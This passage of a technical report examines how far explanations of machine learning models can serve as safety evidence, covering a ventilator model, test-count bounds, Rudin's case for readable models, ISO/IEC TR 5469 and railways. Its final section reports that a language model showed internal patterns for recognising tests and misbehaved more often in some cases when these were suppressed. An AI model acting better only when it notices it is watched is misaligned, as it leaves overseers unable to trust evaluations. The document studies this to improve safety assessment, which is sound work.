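| The explanation comes at the right time | The map appears with each diagnosis | Do clinicians look at it before they act? |
| It is available in the right setting | Clinicians can see it in the clinic | Can they see it wherever they make the decision? |
| It reaches the right audience | Retinal clinicians already use such maps | Will less specialised staff rely on it too? |
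| It has the right format | The map is part of normal clinical practice | Have clinicians shown in a test that they read it correctly? |

Ward and Habli consider this method faithful by definition, because clinicians see the system's actual structure. That is true only of the link between the two networks, since neither network is itself interpretable. If the first network marks fluid where there is none, the second may diagnose a disease that the patient doesn't have. Clinicians can compare the first network's map with the scan, though, which makes it easier to check than most heat maps.

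Ward and Habli report three doubts that earlier research raised about post hoc methods: they don't capture causal relationships, they give no basis for choosing between different explanations that fit the model equally well, and their results can change a lot after a small change to the input. To address these doubts, an assessor could ask for an editing test, any rival explanations the applicant found, and repeated runs. Faithfulness tests supply much of this evidence.

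The pattern ends at "sufficiently interpretable". To turn this into a safety claim, the applicant has to connect it to a hazard, for example by claiming that clinicians who see the map will catch a wrong diagnosis before treatment begins. That claim needs evidence about clinicians as well as the map.

### A safety argument for ventilator patients

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) built a partial safety argument for a real model that uses 25 features to predict whether a patient is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. A score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement of predicting readiness in time. Explanations support three of the lower claims.

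The team calculated which training cases had most helped or harmed the prediction for one test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients who had come off the ventilator too early. The team suspected that such cases could make the model declare patients ready too soon, so it removed them from the training data. An assessor would want to compare the model's error rates with and without that change, measured on the same patients, because a case's influence on one prediction suggests but does not show that removing it improves the model.

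A feature ranking put sedation level first, followed by the oxygen supplied, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians and published checklists supported the ranking. This is a plausibility check, and it has the usual weaknesses of such checks when nobody has tested the explanation itself.

**Robustness.** The model gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93. Counterfactual software found three ways to bring her score below 0.5, by changing five, nine and five features. The software doesn't prove that no smaller change would work, so five is only an upper limit on the number of changes needed. A robustness claim needs a lower limit. Jia and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they conclude that at least five features must change and that this shows robustness for this patient.

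Jia and colleagues mark the robustness claim as unfinished because evidence from one patient is not enough, and they say that the evidence as a whole doesn't justify using the model on patients. An assessor can find out how much weight each explanation carries by removing it from the safety case and checking which claims lose their support. Test scores would still support the performance claim without the feature ranking, but the robustness claim depends entirely on the counterfactuals, which are not enough to support it.

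### Could an explanation replace 30,000 tests?

Statistical testing provides something that explanations normally can't, a limit on how often the model fails. If a pedestrian detector fails on a proportion p of the pictures it will meet, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

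To show that the detector fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 pictures, the applicant needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 47,000. The tests must also be independent and represent real use. If 30,000 frames come from ten drives, many show the same streets, people and weather, so they count as far fewer independent tests.

Functional safety guidance follows the same logic. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises engineers to use the target failure rate and the confidence interval to calculate how large a test set for detecting people should be. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

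An explanation might reduce the number of tests, but proving the explanation would also take testing. If the bound of 1 in 10,000 must hold separately for four types of clothing, the applicant needs 120,000 tests. If the detector ignored clothing, 30,000 tests would be enough for all four. But the applicant would have to prove that changing the clothing almost never changes the output, and a set of heat maps can't prove that. An editing test could, and edited pictures may cost less than new ones, but by the same formula the test would need about 30,000 of them to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 edits change the output.

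An explanation can save tests in a more limited way, by changing what an assessor believes before testing starts. Suppose she fears that the detector has learned a shortcut that would make it fail on 1 in 1,000 pictures, and she puts the probability of this at 50%. She assumes that a detector without the shortcut would pass every test. After about 4,600 tests without a failure, she can put the probability of the shortcut below 1%.

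Now she also has an explanation method with 90% sensitivity and specificity for this kind of shortcut, and it finds nothing. A clean result is nine times as likely without the shortcut (90%) as with it (10%), so she needs only about 2,400 tests, about 2,200 fewer than she would need without the explanation.

To claim that saving, the applicant must demonstrate both figures of 90% on similar models, for instance with planted cues. If the specificity were only 10%, a clean result would be equally likely whether or not the model used the shortcut, so it would save nothing. The saving applies only to the shortcut she had in mind. The 30,000 tests cover every cause of failure that occurs in the test conditions, including causes nobody has thought of, so an explanation doesn't reduce that number.

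### Finding faults and giving assurance

The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the implications of this limitation. Some would accept explanations in a safety case because they help developers find faults early, while others thought that incomplete evidence cannot give assurance.

Functional safety standards already require reviews, even though nobody can convert their effect into a failure rate, and this supports the first position. However, a team that found six faults by studying heat maps may have removed six of seven or six of sixty. *Explainable AI*, which favours using explanations in certification, warns that they can create a false sense of understanding.

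Taken literally, the second position would count against everything in a safety case, because all the evidence is incomplete, including a set of 30,000 pictures. The important difference is that a tester can quantify the uncertainty the pictures leave, by stating that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, in the conditions tested. Few explanations come with such a statement. A further reason for caution, given in ISO/IEC TR 5469, is that understanding the middle layers of a neural network is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation.

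How much weight an explanation can carry depends on how the applicant words the claim. An explanation can be good evidence that the team searched for shortcuts and repaired those it found, but it is poor evidence that no dangerous shortcut remains, even if the file contains many heat maps. Some claims, such as those about a chain of causes, also require a type of explanation that can show what is being claimed.

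### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her main reason is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which cases those are.

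An explanation that predicts a model's outputs well may still describe a different calculation from the model's. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary US score for the risk of reoffending, with a linear model that depended on race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, and may only appear to because race correlates with age and criminal history.

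Many people accept unreadable models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable, especially for tables of meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences;
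- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Complexity also makes human error more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data.

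A readable model also restores some of the uniformity that testers of ordinary software rely on. The three rules and the default give only four branches, and an assessor can check that the program treats everyone in a branch the same way. But people in the same branch still differ, and some of those in the "no arrest" branch will be arrested. An assessor can read the model to see exactly what it computes, but the applicant still needs test data to show how often the result is wrong.

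Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That would suit certification well because the assessor could see what the applicant gains from the opaque model. She admits that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computing effort to build, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

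Her critics have several replies. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, the ethicist Alex John London puts careful empirical validation ahead of explanation because doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. He adds that interpretable models often take much longer to train. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this emphasis on accuracy and reliability the "Validation View". One of its arguments, quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, is that a less accurate test can lead to avoidable illness and death.

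*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* argues that a model is more like an X-ray machine than a drug, because only specialists may operate an X-ray machine and someone has to control its failure modes. It accepts that explainability sometimes reduces performance and recommends weighing the two case by case. In the ventilator study, for example, Jia and colleagues chose a neural network because it performed better than the readable models they tried, though they agree that a readable model is preferable when performance is similar.

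Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A partial statement, such as "the detector missed 90 of 200 people after we erased their reflective strips", can be exactly true, and an assessor can rely on it even though it can't replace the detector.

For a ventilator or insulin pump, which works from a table of measurements, the applicant should therefore try a readable model first and record how it performed. A fully readable model is rarely available for finding pedestrians in camera images, so the realistic choice may be a design with a readable intermediate step, like the eye system's map.

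### What other kinds of evidence establish

An applicant who needs more than an explanation can offer has several options.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Which cue to investigate, and sometimes that the model uses it | How often the model fails, and which other cues matter |
| Statistical testing | An upper bound on the failure rate in the tested conditions | Why it fails, and what happens in other conditions |
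| Formal verification | That no change of a defined kind alters the output | Whether the output was right, and the effect of other changes |
| Uncertainty estimates | How often outputs with a given confidence are right on similar data | Whether this holds for unfamiliar data |
| Runtime monitoring | That the system detects defined signs of trouble and responds safely | Failures that produce no such sign |

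Formal verification uses mathematical proof. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness certificate c for an input x such that the model f gives the same output for every change δ to x smaller than c.

$$\|\delta\| < c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x+\delta)$$

One way to get a certificate is to build a network whose score can't change more than K times as fast as its input. If K is 2, a detector with a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5 keeps its decision for every input change smaller than (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2. This gives a lower limit on the change needed to flip the decision, which the ventilator patient's counterfactuals could not provide.

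The guarantee can be very narrow, however. In an image with a million pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every value by 0.0002 produces a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from the original, and fog changes an image far more than that. A certificate can also hold for a wrong output. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the certificate can guarantee that it will still miss them after any change within the certified range.

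Uncertainty estimates are useful when the system can act on them, such as by slowing the car when confidence is low. Their reliability depends on the test data still resembling real conditions. A detector trained without examples of snow may report high confidence in wrong results when it snows, so the applicant should check the estimates separately in unfamiliar conditions.

**Runtime monitoring** doesn't require anyone to understand the model. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that acts as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. The monitor detects when the AI component has failed without warning and puts the system into a safe state. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also describes conventional backup controllers, limits on the actions a model may take, and voting across the outputs of several models. It says that when there are many inputs, simple limits on each one are unlikely to reveal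 gaps in the training data. It also raises the question of how independent a monitor is if it uses AI too.

Monitoring also requires many tests. If the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 pictures and the monitor catches 90% of those failures, 1 in 10,000 pictures produces an uncaught failure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of failures, the applicant needs about 30 failures, all of them caught. At the natural failure rate, collecting 30 takes about 30,000 test pictures. Engineers can produce failures deliberately instead, but must then argue that these resemble the real ones. The main advantage of monitoring is that existing safety standards already cover monitors made of ordinary code.

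### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether existing standards can cover it. At that time, some functional safety standards explicitly forbade AI.

| Class | Can existing functional safety standards cover it? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Apply them |
| II | Partly | Add further requirements, methods and tests to achieve the necessary risk reduction |
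| III | No | No suitable set of methods was known when the report appeared |

A separate scale describes how the product uses the technology. At level A, the AI is in the safety-related system, either in a function that can make decisions automatically (A1) or in one that can't, such as diagnostics (A2). At level B, engineers use the AI only during development. At level C, the AI isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. At level D, the AI is isolated well enough to have no effect on safety functions, so existing standards suffice whatever its class.

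One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run a pedestrian detector may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The network's usage level is A1 because it can trigger the brake.

A sufficiently complete explanation could move a technology into a better class. The report says that engineers can treat a model as Class I if they can analyse and verify what it has learned, or extract what it has learned and turn it into validated engineering knowledge. This is realistic for a simple linear model. According to the report, the parameters of neural networks are often too complex for this, so a few heat maps would not change the detector's class. An applicant may do better to redesign the product so that a conventional safety function controls the risk, which moves the AI to level C.

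The report contains guidance but no requirements. Part 1 of its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page lists Part 1 as a project for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the work is needed because existing general standards don't fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for industry to adopt. Part 3, which has examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Applicants should check whether Part 1 has been published before relying on the older report.

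### What railways are missing

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train maker Alstom report that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. The strictest railway functions, at safety integrity level 4, may have a dangerous failure at most once in 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous running.

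The review contrasts these rates with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The gap is real, but the rates are per hour and accuracy is per decision. An obstacle detector that examines ten pictures a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99% accuracy it gets 360 of them wrong. Missing an obstacle in one picture need not cause a collision if the detector finds it in the next. But if fog hides the obstacle in every picture, the extra pictures don't help. An applicant would have to work out how errors in single pictures combine into a dangerous failure.

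Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe several gaps:

- Railways lack standards that state what an AI function must achieve, so an applicant has nothing to demonstrate compliance with.
- Researchers on explanation methods concentrate on images, while railways also depend on tables and time series.
- SHAP rests on assumptions that engineers should track and verify, because correlated inputs can make its results misleading.
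- When operating conditions drift, retraining a model may also mean revising the conditions it is approved for, which is slow and expensive.

The paper concludes that, for now, a model that is interpretable by design is the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation. Its example is a 1991 expert system for interlocking, the function that keeps trains off conflicting routes. But the paper is too optimistic about other industries when it states that explicit requirements already support safety-critical AI in aerospace and cars. EASA's objectives are still guidance, and ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements for the product.

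### Large language models

Developers of large language models mostly assess the safety of their own models before release. Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for such assessments, including test results, expert judgement, field data and mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's internals.

Nobody understands a large network well enough to base a safety argument on its components, but mechanistic evidence can show how far to trust other evidence. Anthropic's 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that researchers had found internal patterns linked to recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This was a reason to put less weight on good behaviour in tests, and it was stronger evidence than a heat map would be because the researchers had intervened on the model.

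Such evidence applies to one version of a model. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a language model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. An owner who cites the developer's internal analysis in a safety case should therefore name the model version and repeat the application's own tests whenever the model changes.
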